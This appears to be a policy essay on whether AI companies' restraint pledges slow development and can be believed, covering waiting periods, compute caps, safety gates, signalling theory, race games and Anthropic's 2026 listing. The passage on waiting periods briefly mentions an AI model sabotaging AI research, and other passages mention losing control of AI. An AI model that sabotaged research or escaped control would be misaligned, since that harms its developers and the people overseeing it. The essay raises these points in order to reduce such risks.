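Gould and Bostock's figures are not an independent check because they come from the same forecasting model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a much simpler calculation. If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Even on the generous assumption that all progress stops during each wait, Häggström finds the result hopelessly inadequate. The difference between 84 days and Gould and Bostock's 37 depends partly on that assumption and partly on the number of generations.

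*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links the length of task AI can complete to growth in computing power, which is also needed for the experiments that lead to better methods. In its model, slower growth in computing power slows progress proportionally, and better software cannot produce runaway progress by itself. If the model is right, limits on chips would matter a great deal, and waiting periods would matter less than the AI Futures Project expects.

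Automation may also speed up research less than takeoff models assume. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra research effort helps only as far as people have the tools to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Thousands of automated researchers could be waiting for one another. In that case, dangerous capabilities would arrive later with or without a pledge, and denying a company its newest model for two weeks would probably slow its research less.

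None of these calculations shows the voluntary steps having a large effect. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei wrote in the September essay that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that his proposed 60-day wait would add about four months, and the 14-day wait about one month. A longer statutory wait would come closer to the year or two he described.

Lifland's group wants far more than that. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. It would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build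 powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. This disagreement could bias the group towards describing the pledges as small. But Lifland called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice, and welcomed longer waits.

### Waiting periods, caps and safety gates

A company that wanted to slow development by more than a few weeks could lengthen its waiting period, limit the computing power it uses for capability research, or adopt a safety gate, which stops it from going further until it has shown that a model is safe enough.

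| Method | Estimated delay | How an outsider could see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 2 weeks to 5 months, for waits of 14 to 90 days | Moderately hard: needs the date of each model and records of which model did which work |
| Cap on research computing power | About a year, for a 15 per cent cap | Easier in principle: needs audited records of all the company's chips |
| Safety gate | Anything from nothing to an indefinite halt | Hard: needs an expert judgement about whether the model is safe |

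#### Caps on research computing power

Larsen and Dean propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of self-improvement by a year.

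That is a much larger effect than the waiting periods have, but the measure is also much harsher, because going from 64 to 15 per cent removes more than three quarters of the research computing power. The case for a cap is that it works at once, whether or not AI is doing the research, and that the company can earn money by using the freed chips to serve customers.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, accepts that input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but considers them fairly easy to game. A company could label capability research as something else, or do it on chips outside the audit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a longer web version of their proposal, concedes that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argues that further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. The chips also remain available,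 so a company that abandoned the cap could switch them back and speed up sharply.

In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a way around the labelling problem. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for "transparent" safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from that research. Auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety work, because having to publish would discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research.

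#### Waiting periods

The main argument for waiting periods is that they slow the loop in which AI builds better AI, and have more effect as that loop speeds up. They also give people time to test a model before it can influence its successors. The August proposal would let companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which would delay when an AI model could sabotage the research. However, a short wait achieves little while humans still do much of the work, and a company could have a barred model ready to use when the rule lapsed.

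To show a breach, an outsider has to know when a model existed and what the company used it for. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to establish the date. The company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, and may then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ends. Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so the company could not substitute a later version without the auditor noticing. The paper proposes starting with a wait of 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, and letting training continue during it. It argues that blocking training would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused improvements in method accumulate.

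#### Safety gates

A gate restricts development according to how dangerous a model is. A company can go ahead if its model is safe, but must stop for as long as necessary if no one can make a convincing case that it is. In August, Lifland and colleagues regarded a well-run gate as the ideal. Regulators might, for example, require a company to keep the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe below 1 per cent a month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. The think tank IFP proposes a related "if-then" rule, under which a company that crossed a threshold for risky automated research would have incentives to move resources to other uses.

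Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that a gate may act too late, like a driver who waits until the edge of a cliff to brake and so depends on the brakes working exactly as expected. A gate on deployment also does not cover some dangers, such as the theft of research methods from a company that has not yet built a dangerous model. Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a highly capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. The same uncertainty could also lead to a halt that lasts too long.

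This disagreement is more about timing than about the ideal. Lifland and colleagues had already warned that gates need more preparation and depend on subjective judgements. Westover wants a science of risk assessment to develop while simpler, temporary limits are in force, such as a six-month waiting period and a cap on research computing power.

Compute caps and waiting periods also work together. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but say this view could easily change. Politics aside, they would use both, the cap to slow development immediately and the waiting period for its long-term effects. If one were much easier to introduce, they would push for that one.

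## What makes a promise of restraint believable

A pledge slows development only if the company keeps it, and outsiders usually have to judge whether it will before they can see what it does. Economists and political scientists study this as a signalling problem, in which one party knows its own intentions and may gain by misleading another, who has to infer them. In the simplest version, a company is sincere if it would keep its promise even when that became expensive, and insincere otherwise. Real companies' leaders disagree and change their minds, but this simplification makes it easier to see what a listener can learn from a pledge.

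### Why words alone tell a listener little

Sincere and insincere companies gain the same goodwill by announcing support for a slowdown, so both do it, and a listener cannot use the announcement to tell them apart. If almost every company makes the same announcement, refusing to make it may be more informative.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because a signal must reliably accompany ethical behaviour. One test is how hard it would be for a company to send the signal without doing what it stands for. Rosenstock also notes that a signal requiring a large sacrifice might be incompatible with competitive success. A sincere company may therefore be unable to give outsiders the proof they want and still compete.

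People can believe what a speaker tells them when both sides want the same thing. If I gain only when you correctly learn how a coin landed, you can believe my report. Companies asking for public trust are rarely in that position, since most gain from being trusted whether or not they deserve it.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a state's leaders can make a threat or commitment more believable. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters at home. They can also sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that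 the logic preventing bluffs in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek added two more kinds of cost by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. The sender incurs instalment costs in the future, whatever happens. It incurs reducible costs at once, but can recover some of them by keeping its word. The AI examples below are adapted from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

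| Kind of signal | When the company pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks the promise | Publicly committing to test every model before using it |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building a large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Paying for continuing checks on how it uses its chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret, which makes later safety checks cheaper |

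Most real acts combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example of a nuclear base on an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. A testing facility is also partly a reducible cost if it makes the promised tests cheaper to run.

How well a penalty deters insincere promises depends partly on how likely outsiders are to catch a breach. Suppose that being believed is worth $100 million to a company and that getting caught breaking the promise would cost it $300 million. A sincere company expects to keep its promise and pay nothing. If outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of catching a breach, an insincere company expects to pay $60 million, so it still gains $40 million by making the promise. At a 50 per cent chance, it expects to pay $150 million and would do better to stay silent. Better checking therefore makes the promise evidence of sincerity. A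 contract or law can also deter insincere promises by raising the penalty.

Sunk costs distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones less clearly. If both kinds of company would gain $100 million from being believed, neither will spend $150 million on a testing facility just to be believed. The spending distinguishes them only if the sincere company has another reason for it, such as a real use for the facility or a hope that its example will persuade rivals to slow down too.

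A penalty large enough to discourage false promises may still be too small to make a company keep a sincere one. If breaking the promise later becomes worth $1 billion, a $300 million penalty will not prevent it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power shift problem. They study how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they warn that an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had an overwhelming advantage. They also describe a type shift problem, in which good intentions change because new leaders take over or existing leaders change their aims. Both problems also apply to AI companies, whose models could become far more valuable after they make a promise.

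Quek also tested how people respond to costly signals, in four online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory and whose signal cost it 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
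|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made a threat more believable only when the country could recover the cost by carrying out the threat. For the other kinds of cost, belief was slightly lower at low cost than at no cost. Those drops could be chance, though Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. High costs clearly made threats more believable than costless ones, except for instalment costs, where the gain could also be chance. The experiments measured what persuades people, which may differ from what should persuade them. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 per cent of participants found even the costless threat credible.

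### How far one act should change a listener's mind

The updating rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the company is sincere before it acts, and the posterior odds are those odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sincere company would act this way, divided by the probability that an insincere one would.

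Suppose the odds that a company is sincere are 1 to 3, or 25 per cent, before it lets an outside auditor inspect its training records. If 60 per cent of sincere companies would allow the inspection and 20 per cent of insincere ones would, sincere companies are three times as likely to allow it. This likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent.

Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 100 companies like this one, 25 are sincere and 75 are not. Fifteen of the sincere ones let the auditor in (60 per cent of 25), and so do 15 of the insincere ones (20 per cent of 75). A company that lets the auditor in is therefore equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If all 100 had only announced that they cared about safety, the odds that any one of them was sincere would still be 1 to 3.

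By the same rule, if the company had the chance to admit an auditor and refused, the likelihood ratio is 40 per cent divided by 80 per cent, or one half. The odds fall to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14 per cent.

Nobody can look up these percentages for a real company, so it helps to try a range of likelihood ratios. With a ratio of 1.5, the invented company would end at 33 per cent, and with a ratio of 5, at about 63 per cent. If two people disagree about a company, they can also use the calculation to see whether they started from different priors or read the act differently.

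The easiest way to misuse the rule is to treat related signals as independent. Suppose a company delays a training run, its chief executive gives an interview about the delay, and it moves the idle staff to safety research. A listener who gives each signal a ratio of 3 multiplies the odds by 27, which raises the probability that the company is sincere from 25 to 90 per cent. But almost any company that had delayed a run would talk about it, so the interview adds nothing. The listener should judge the transfer of staff by comparing companies that have already delayed. If 80 per cent of the sincere ones would move their staff and 60 per cent of the insincere ones would, the ratio is 4 to 3. The delay alone brings the odds to 1 to 1, and the transfer raises them to 4 to 3, or 57 per cent. Anthropic's training delay in November and its transfer of staff may be related in this way.

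### The first Claude delay

The best-known costly signal by an AI company is Anthropic's decision not to release its first chatbot in 2022, when it had about 50 employees. *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that the company finished training Claude that summer, but that Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing it and chose to continue internal safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

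CSET interpreted Anthropic's delay as a costly signal. By waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. CSET classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and argued that Anthropic wanted to promote industry norms rather than recover it through a larger market share.

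Classifying the delay as an instalment cost fits Quek's definition, because the losses came after the decision and Anthropic could not undo them. But the company could have ended the delay at any time. Quek notes that instalment costs of this kind create their own commitment problem, since the sender may stop incurring them.

Perrigo says that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" in a podcast interview and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, as NDTV reported in February 2026. Both judgements rely on knowing how successful ChatGPT became. What a choice reveals about a company depends on what its leaders expected to lose when they made it, and in the summer of 2022 nobody had seen a chatbot become a mass-market product. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, so he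 did expect to lose something, but probably less than billions of dollars.

The timing also suggests that part of the delay was unavoidable. Amodei says that Anthropic's thinking, once someone else had started the race, was "now we can release our model". But Claude launched more than three months after ChatGPT. If Anthropic had held back only to avoid starting a race, it could have released Claude within weeks. Perhaps it wanted more time for safety testing, or perhaps a company of its size did not yet have the staff and computing power to serve the public. If it lacked the staff and computing power, some of the wait before ChatGPT's launch would have happened anyway.

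Money could also explain why the delay ended. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had invested $500 million in Anthropic, collapsed in November 2022, giving Anthropic a new reason to start selling.

Anthropic did not announce the decision at the time, which favours CSET's interpretation. The company described it publicly in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), explaining that it had put safety research ahead of public deployment and had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A decision that the public does not hear about for months is a poor way to impress the public, though investors and possible recruits may have known earlier.

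The delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up money for safety in 2022, and weaker evidence about later years. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model the public could use, which showed that it would not always let others go first.

### When a costly act is also good business

Sceptics object that an apparently selfless delay may be an investment, because a reputation for caution attracts staff, customers and friendly regulators. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, gave the objection some support when he told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, Anthropic could recover some of the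 cost of the 2022 delay, and CSET was too quick to treat that cost as permanent.

A later decision shows how hard it is to separate safety motives from commercial ones. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says the company published a 244-page report on the model and gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic gave up revenue from a general release, but it also gained excellent advertising by presenting the model as too powerful to sell.

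An act can be evidence of sincerity even if the company also had a strategic reason for it. The likelihood ratio already accounts for that reason, because it compares how often a sincere company would act this way with how often a company that cared only about profit would. If both would do so equally often, the ratio is 1 and the act shows nothing about sincerity. If most companies that cared only about profit would have released the model, withholding it is still some evidence of sincerity.

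A commercial motive can also make a promise more reliable. A company that profits from its reputation for safety has a reason to protect that reputation, whatever its leaders' character. But the reason lasts only while caution is profitable. If the next model is worth more than the reputation, only a sincere company will stay careful. Conduct in ordinary times therefore does little to distinguish sincere companies from those that are careful for commercial reasons. Outsiders learn more from decisions where caution was expensive and brought little publicity, or where the company gave other people the means to expose it later.

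### The argument that one company's restraint is futile

A sincere company may still refuse to slow down alone because it expects less careful rivals to carry on and build dangerous models at about the same time. It would also lose customers, its best researchers and its influence over the rules. Amodei told an interviewer that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company", according to Fortune (2026). The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also cited "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported.

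The argument claims both that restraint hurts the company and that it does no good, and these claims need separate evidence. Amodei's remark supports only the first. His own account of 2022 is evidence against the second, since he said that by holding Claude back, "probably the world gained a few months". If he is right, restraint gained some time even though the company was small and the race had hardly begun. But he cannot know how soon OpenAI would have released ChatGPT if Claude had not been held back, and he has an interest in thinking that the sacrifice achieved something.

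The argument also assumes that a company must either stay in the race or leave it. But a company can wait two weeks before using a new model, or use a tenth of its computing power for something else, and still be in the race. An argument against quitting is no reason to dismiss such steps, though the estimates of delay showed that they may achieve little for other reasons.

Every AI company can say that it keeps going only because its rivals won't stop. They may all be telling the truth, in which case all of them would stop if each could be sure the others would too. Or some may prefer to race and use their rivals as an excuse. Which is true depends on what each company would do if its rivals slowed down.

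### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company races no matter what the other does, but in an assurance game each would slow down if it were sure the other would too. The table ranks the outcomes for companies A and B in both games, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |
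| A slows, B races | A gets 1, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| A races, B slows | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 1 |
| Both race | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The games differ only in whether A would rather race or slow down when its rival slows down. In the assurance game A prefers to slow down (4 against 3), so two companies that trust each other can both slow down, and neither will want to race. If they don't trust each other, both race, because slowing down alone is still the worst outcome.

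If we treat the rankings as real values, we can calculate how much A needs to trust B. If *q* is the probability that B slows, then in the assurance game A expects 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) from slowing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so slowing is better when *q* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by exactly 1 at every value of *q*, so no amount of trust makes slowing the better choice.

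#### What "we will slow if they do" reveals

In the assurance game, a company that promises to slow down if its rival does would want to keep that promise. It needs good evidence about its rival, but no threat of a penalty. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the company does better by racing once its rival has slowed, so its promise is reliable only with the quick detection and response described earlier, or with a penalty from someone else.

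The statement alone does not show which game the company is playing. A company that intends to race gains if its rival slows down, because its outcome rises from 2 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 2 to 3 in the assurance game. Any company therefore has a reason to say "we will slow if they do" if that might persuade its rival to slow down first.

In a less hopeful case, called Deadlock, both companies would rather race together than slow together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this ordering, in which two unsafe developers get 2 each per round and two safe ones get 1 each. But unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe developers can expect 59 each, and two unsafe ones 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent,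 both would be better off if both were safe, even though unsafe development remains tempting in every round. So two companies that agree about the profits of racing could still disagree about a joint slowdown if one thinks the risk is 5 per cent and the other thinks it is 30.

A company's response to a concrete offer shows which game it is in better than its statements do. Suppose B proposes that both companies slow down for three months and let the same inspectors check their chips. A company in an assurance game will gladly accept. A company in a prisoner's dilemma should also accept if the inspection is good, because it ranks a joint slowdown (3) above a joint race (2), but it will prefer loose rules it might evade. A company in Deadlock will look for a reason to refuse. If a company keeps calling for a joint slowdown but resists every means of checking one, outsiders should suspect that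 it wants only its rivals to slow down, though it may have legitimate concerns about secrecy or competition law.

A company can also learn about its rivals by slowing down first. If company A slows briefly and company B visibly follows, A learns that B does not race regardless of what others do. If B speeds up instead, A has lost some time but can resume. This answers part of the futility argument, because a brief, visible slowdown can be worthwhile for what it reveals about rivals, even if it delays AI very little.

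#### Which game are the companies in?

Most writing on this question concerns countries. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is what makes winning attractive, then rivals might attack to prevent it, and its builders would be taking a high risk of losing control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the view that each side does best by racing, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be overestimated. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and allows the downsides of racing to exceed the benefits of winning.

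Companies may not fit these models. A company that falls behind can go bankrupt within a few years, and its shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) therefore ask whether two companies that care only about profit would ever slow down without government help.

In their model each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady but slower rate. If the more advanced company's capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. "Pacing" means developing only as fast as safety improves. In the simplest case, where the risk is constant once capabilities are ahead of safety, pacing together is more profitable than racing together when

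λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the yearly rate of disaster, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed, and α − β is the rate at which each company's profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year in a race and safety advances at half of full development speed, both companies do better by pacing once the yearly risk of disaster is above 5 per cent.

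That condition alone does not stop one company from breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, both companies race, and when it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, much as in the assurance game, so the outcome can depend on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient companies make pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

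In the model, one company's restraint can also be worthwhile without a matching promise from its rival. If the risk is high enough, a company can pause alone and benefit because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. The rival only has to believe that racing ahead could destroy its business, so the result doesn't require its goodwill. But it does depend on the companies seeing the risk and on the disaster hurting their profits. A company that expects others to suffer most of the harm has less reason to hold back.

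Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a case in which companies develop models internally for a fixed period before rivals can see them. A longer period lets a company build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking away more attractive. A release pause could therefore make joint pacing harder to sustain if the company keeps developing models in private, because rivals would know less about its progress. A company can reduce this problem by reporting on models it has not released, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, if it does so soon after training them.

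## How investors and a stock-market listing change the incentives

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the faster profits would grow in a race, the higher the yearly risk of disaster must be before pacing is worthwhile. If profits in the earlier example grew by 50 per cent a year instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 5 per cent to 25. Outsiders can now estimate how much Anthropic earns by moving fast, because it published its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

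### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

| Item | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | January to March 2026 |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | April to June 2026 |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | July to September 2026 |
| Operating profit | $974 million | April to June 2026 |
| Operating loss | $567 million | July to September 2026 |
| Cash and short-term investments | $131 billion | 30 June 2026 |
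| Raised by selling shares | About $118 billion before fees | November 2026 |
| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion | Signed by early November 2026 |

Most of these figures come from the amended S-1 of 2 November, which Rijo (2026) examines in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The cash figure is from Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*. Anthropic was not short of money when it listed, although the original S-1 of 26 October showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. According to a Register article quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation.

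Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on how good its latest models are. Growth fell from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed this partly to users disliking several Claude models and being impressed by a rival OpenAI model. Kedrosky noted that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage. These customers can quickly move work to a competitor because they don't have to wait for a subscription to end.

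If a six-week pause delayed all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, at a growth rate of 47 per cent a quarter, revenue on any later date would be about 16 per cent lower than without the pause. That is about $4 billion in a quarter that was on course for $25 billion, and it is a rough upper limit. The real cost of the November training delay is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models during the delay.

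The spending commitments are nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and Rijo says they stretch over about two decades. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so it has promised its suppliers roughly 13 years of current revenue. It can pay this comfortably only if revenue keeps growing. The commitments also kept rising while Amodei called for pacing. The part owed to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the original S-1 and the first amendment.

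Some of these contracts would be much easier to leave than others. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel with ninety days' notice. Leaving it would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion in payments during the notice period. A lease on a data centre in Kentucky runs for twenty years. A company that expected to slow down would want contracts it could cancel at short notice, so the terms of its contracts are worth reading alongside its promises.

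Still, a contract for chips requires a company to pay for them but doesn't require it to train models on them. Anthropic can use the same chips to serve customers. The contracts therefore push it to sell more AI, and to train stronger models only to the extent that customers demand them. A cap on research computing power, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would be easier to reconcile with these contracts than a limit on buying chips.

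Several of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) pointed out that Amazon and Google are its largest shareholders and also its largest business partners. *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* (Parekh, 2026) reports that chip companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. These investors gain as both suppliers and shareholders when Anthropic buys more computing power, and would lose in both roles if it bought less.

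A slowdown that lowers the share price makes employees who hold shares poorer, and a company whose shares are falling has to pay more to recruit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and that the company has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public-benefit fund. These pledges reduce the founders' personal gain from a high share price but don't remove their interest in one, since people who plan to give their shares away usually want them to be worth a lot.

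Outside shareholders hold a minority of the votes, so their influence comes mostly through the share price. At the listing price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and investors would pay that much only if they expected years of rapid growth.

Anthropic's cash, however, makes it easier to slow down. With $131 billion in June and about $118 billion more from the share sale, the company could survive a pause far longer than six weeks. If it later says that it cannot afford to wait, outsiders should ask whether it means it would run out of money or fall behind.

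### The steps of a US listing

How much a company gives up by promising to slow down depends on the stage of its stock-market listing, so the date of a promise is part of the evidence for judging it.

A company preparing to list its shares first sends a draft S-1 privately to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, whose staff comment on it before the public sees it. Anthropic did this on 1 June and published a notice a few sentences long, saying the filing gave it "the option to go public" (Anthropic, 2026). The shares are not yet publicly traded, so a promise to slow down has no immediate effect on a public share price. But the company will have to describe its plans to investors within months, and readers will compare that description with the promise.

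From then on, the law limits what the company may publish. Before the public filing, the company generally may not offer its shares, and the regulator can treat publicity that raises interest in them as an offer. After the filing, written offers must be made in a prospectus or meet special conditions. Ordinary business news is still allowed. Amodei published his September essay between the private and the public filing, when an article predicting huge profits would have been legally risky. An essay about danger is easier to defend, even if some readers conclude from it that the company's products must be extraordinary.

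The S-1 must be public for at least 15 days before the company starts its roadshow, the meetings where it presents the offer to investors. Anthropic waited exactly 15 days, from 26 October to 10 November. A firm promise to slow down in the S-1 may matter to buyers, who can sue over misleading statements. A company therefore has a reason to make its promises vague or conditional before the S-1 becomes public.

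A promise to slow down can cost a company the most cash when it prices its shares. Anthropic opened its roadshow by offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). On 18 November it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million, of which it was selling 956 million itself (Anthropic, 2026). If a promise to slow down had lowered that price by 5 per cent, Anthropic would have received about $4 billion less.

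The sale closed on 20 November, after the banks handling it had bought a further 147 million shares. Ten days later, Amodei announced the training delay, the 14-day waiting period and the release pause. By then, these steps could not reduce the amount Anthropic had raised, and any loss would fall on shareholders, including those who had just bought. The steps are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than they would have been on 10 November, before the sale closed. It would help to know when Anthropic decided on the delay, which ran "from November". If it decided before 18 November, buyers had a strong interest in knowing before they paid.

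Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a promise to the banks not to sell their shares for a period after the listing. It often lasts 180 days, though some companies let employees sell part of their holdings earlier. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million shares in Anthropic's offering, some 2 per cent of the total, so nearly all of their wealth in the company still depends on the later price. A standard 180-day lock-up would end in mid-May 2027. Insiders will want a high price then, and a company that had promised to hold back a model until its safety work was finished would be under particular pressure to declare that work finished.

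After that, Anthropic will publish regular financial reports. Its S-1 already covers the third quarter, so its next full set of figures will be for the whole of 2026. Each report lets investors compare growth with their expectations. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. No such test has happened yet, because Anthropic announced its pauses in the middle of its first quarter as a listed company.

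### Why OpenAI waited and Anthropic did not

By June, both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed privately to go public. On 12 September, the day Amodei published his first essay, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026. He said the company had work to do on "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" and called this an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Anthropic published its S-1 registration statement six weeks later.

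By early December, Anthropic's shares were trading on the Nasdaq as ANT, and OpenAI was still private. Parekh wrote in late October that observers expected OpenAI to list in 2027 (*AI: Anthropic's S-1*, 2026).

The dates do not show that OpenAI put safety ahead of money and Anthropic did the reverse. Postponing a listing does not slow any research, and a private company can still raise money from investors who want growth. By staying private, OpenAI also avoids publishing the kind of figures that outsiders now have for Anthropic. A listing can also make restraint easier to afford, since Anthropic began its training delay with a great deal of new cash.

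Altman cited safety, but other factors may also explain why OpenAI delayed its IPO. In *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, Hetzscholdt (2026) argues that safety was only part of a "perfect storm" that included infrastructure costs, mounting losses and volatile valuations. In *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) observe that Altman spoke as public fear of AI catastrophe was growing, which would have made it an awkward time to sell shares whatever he thought about the risk.

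Anthropic's success in November shows that investors would buy shares in a frontier AI company, but Altman could not have known this in September. According to Parekh, the valuation being discussed for Anthropic had fallen from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion before the price range came out. OpenAI's own listing will be a better test. If safety was the reason, OpenAI should be able to say what safety work it has completed before it lists. If the reason was market conditions, it will list when prices are good, even if the problems Altman described remain unsolved.

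### How investors and customers have reacted

Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its warnings. A funding round in May valued it at $965 billion. Its chief executive then called for the whole industry to slow down, and the company told investors that its technology might endanger humanity. In November it sold shares above the expected range, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*). Revenue also grew enormously in those months, so the rise shows only that the warnings did not put investors off, not that investors liked them.

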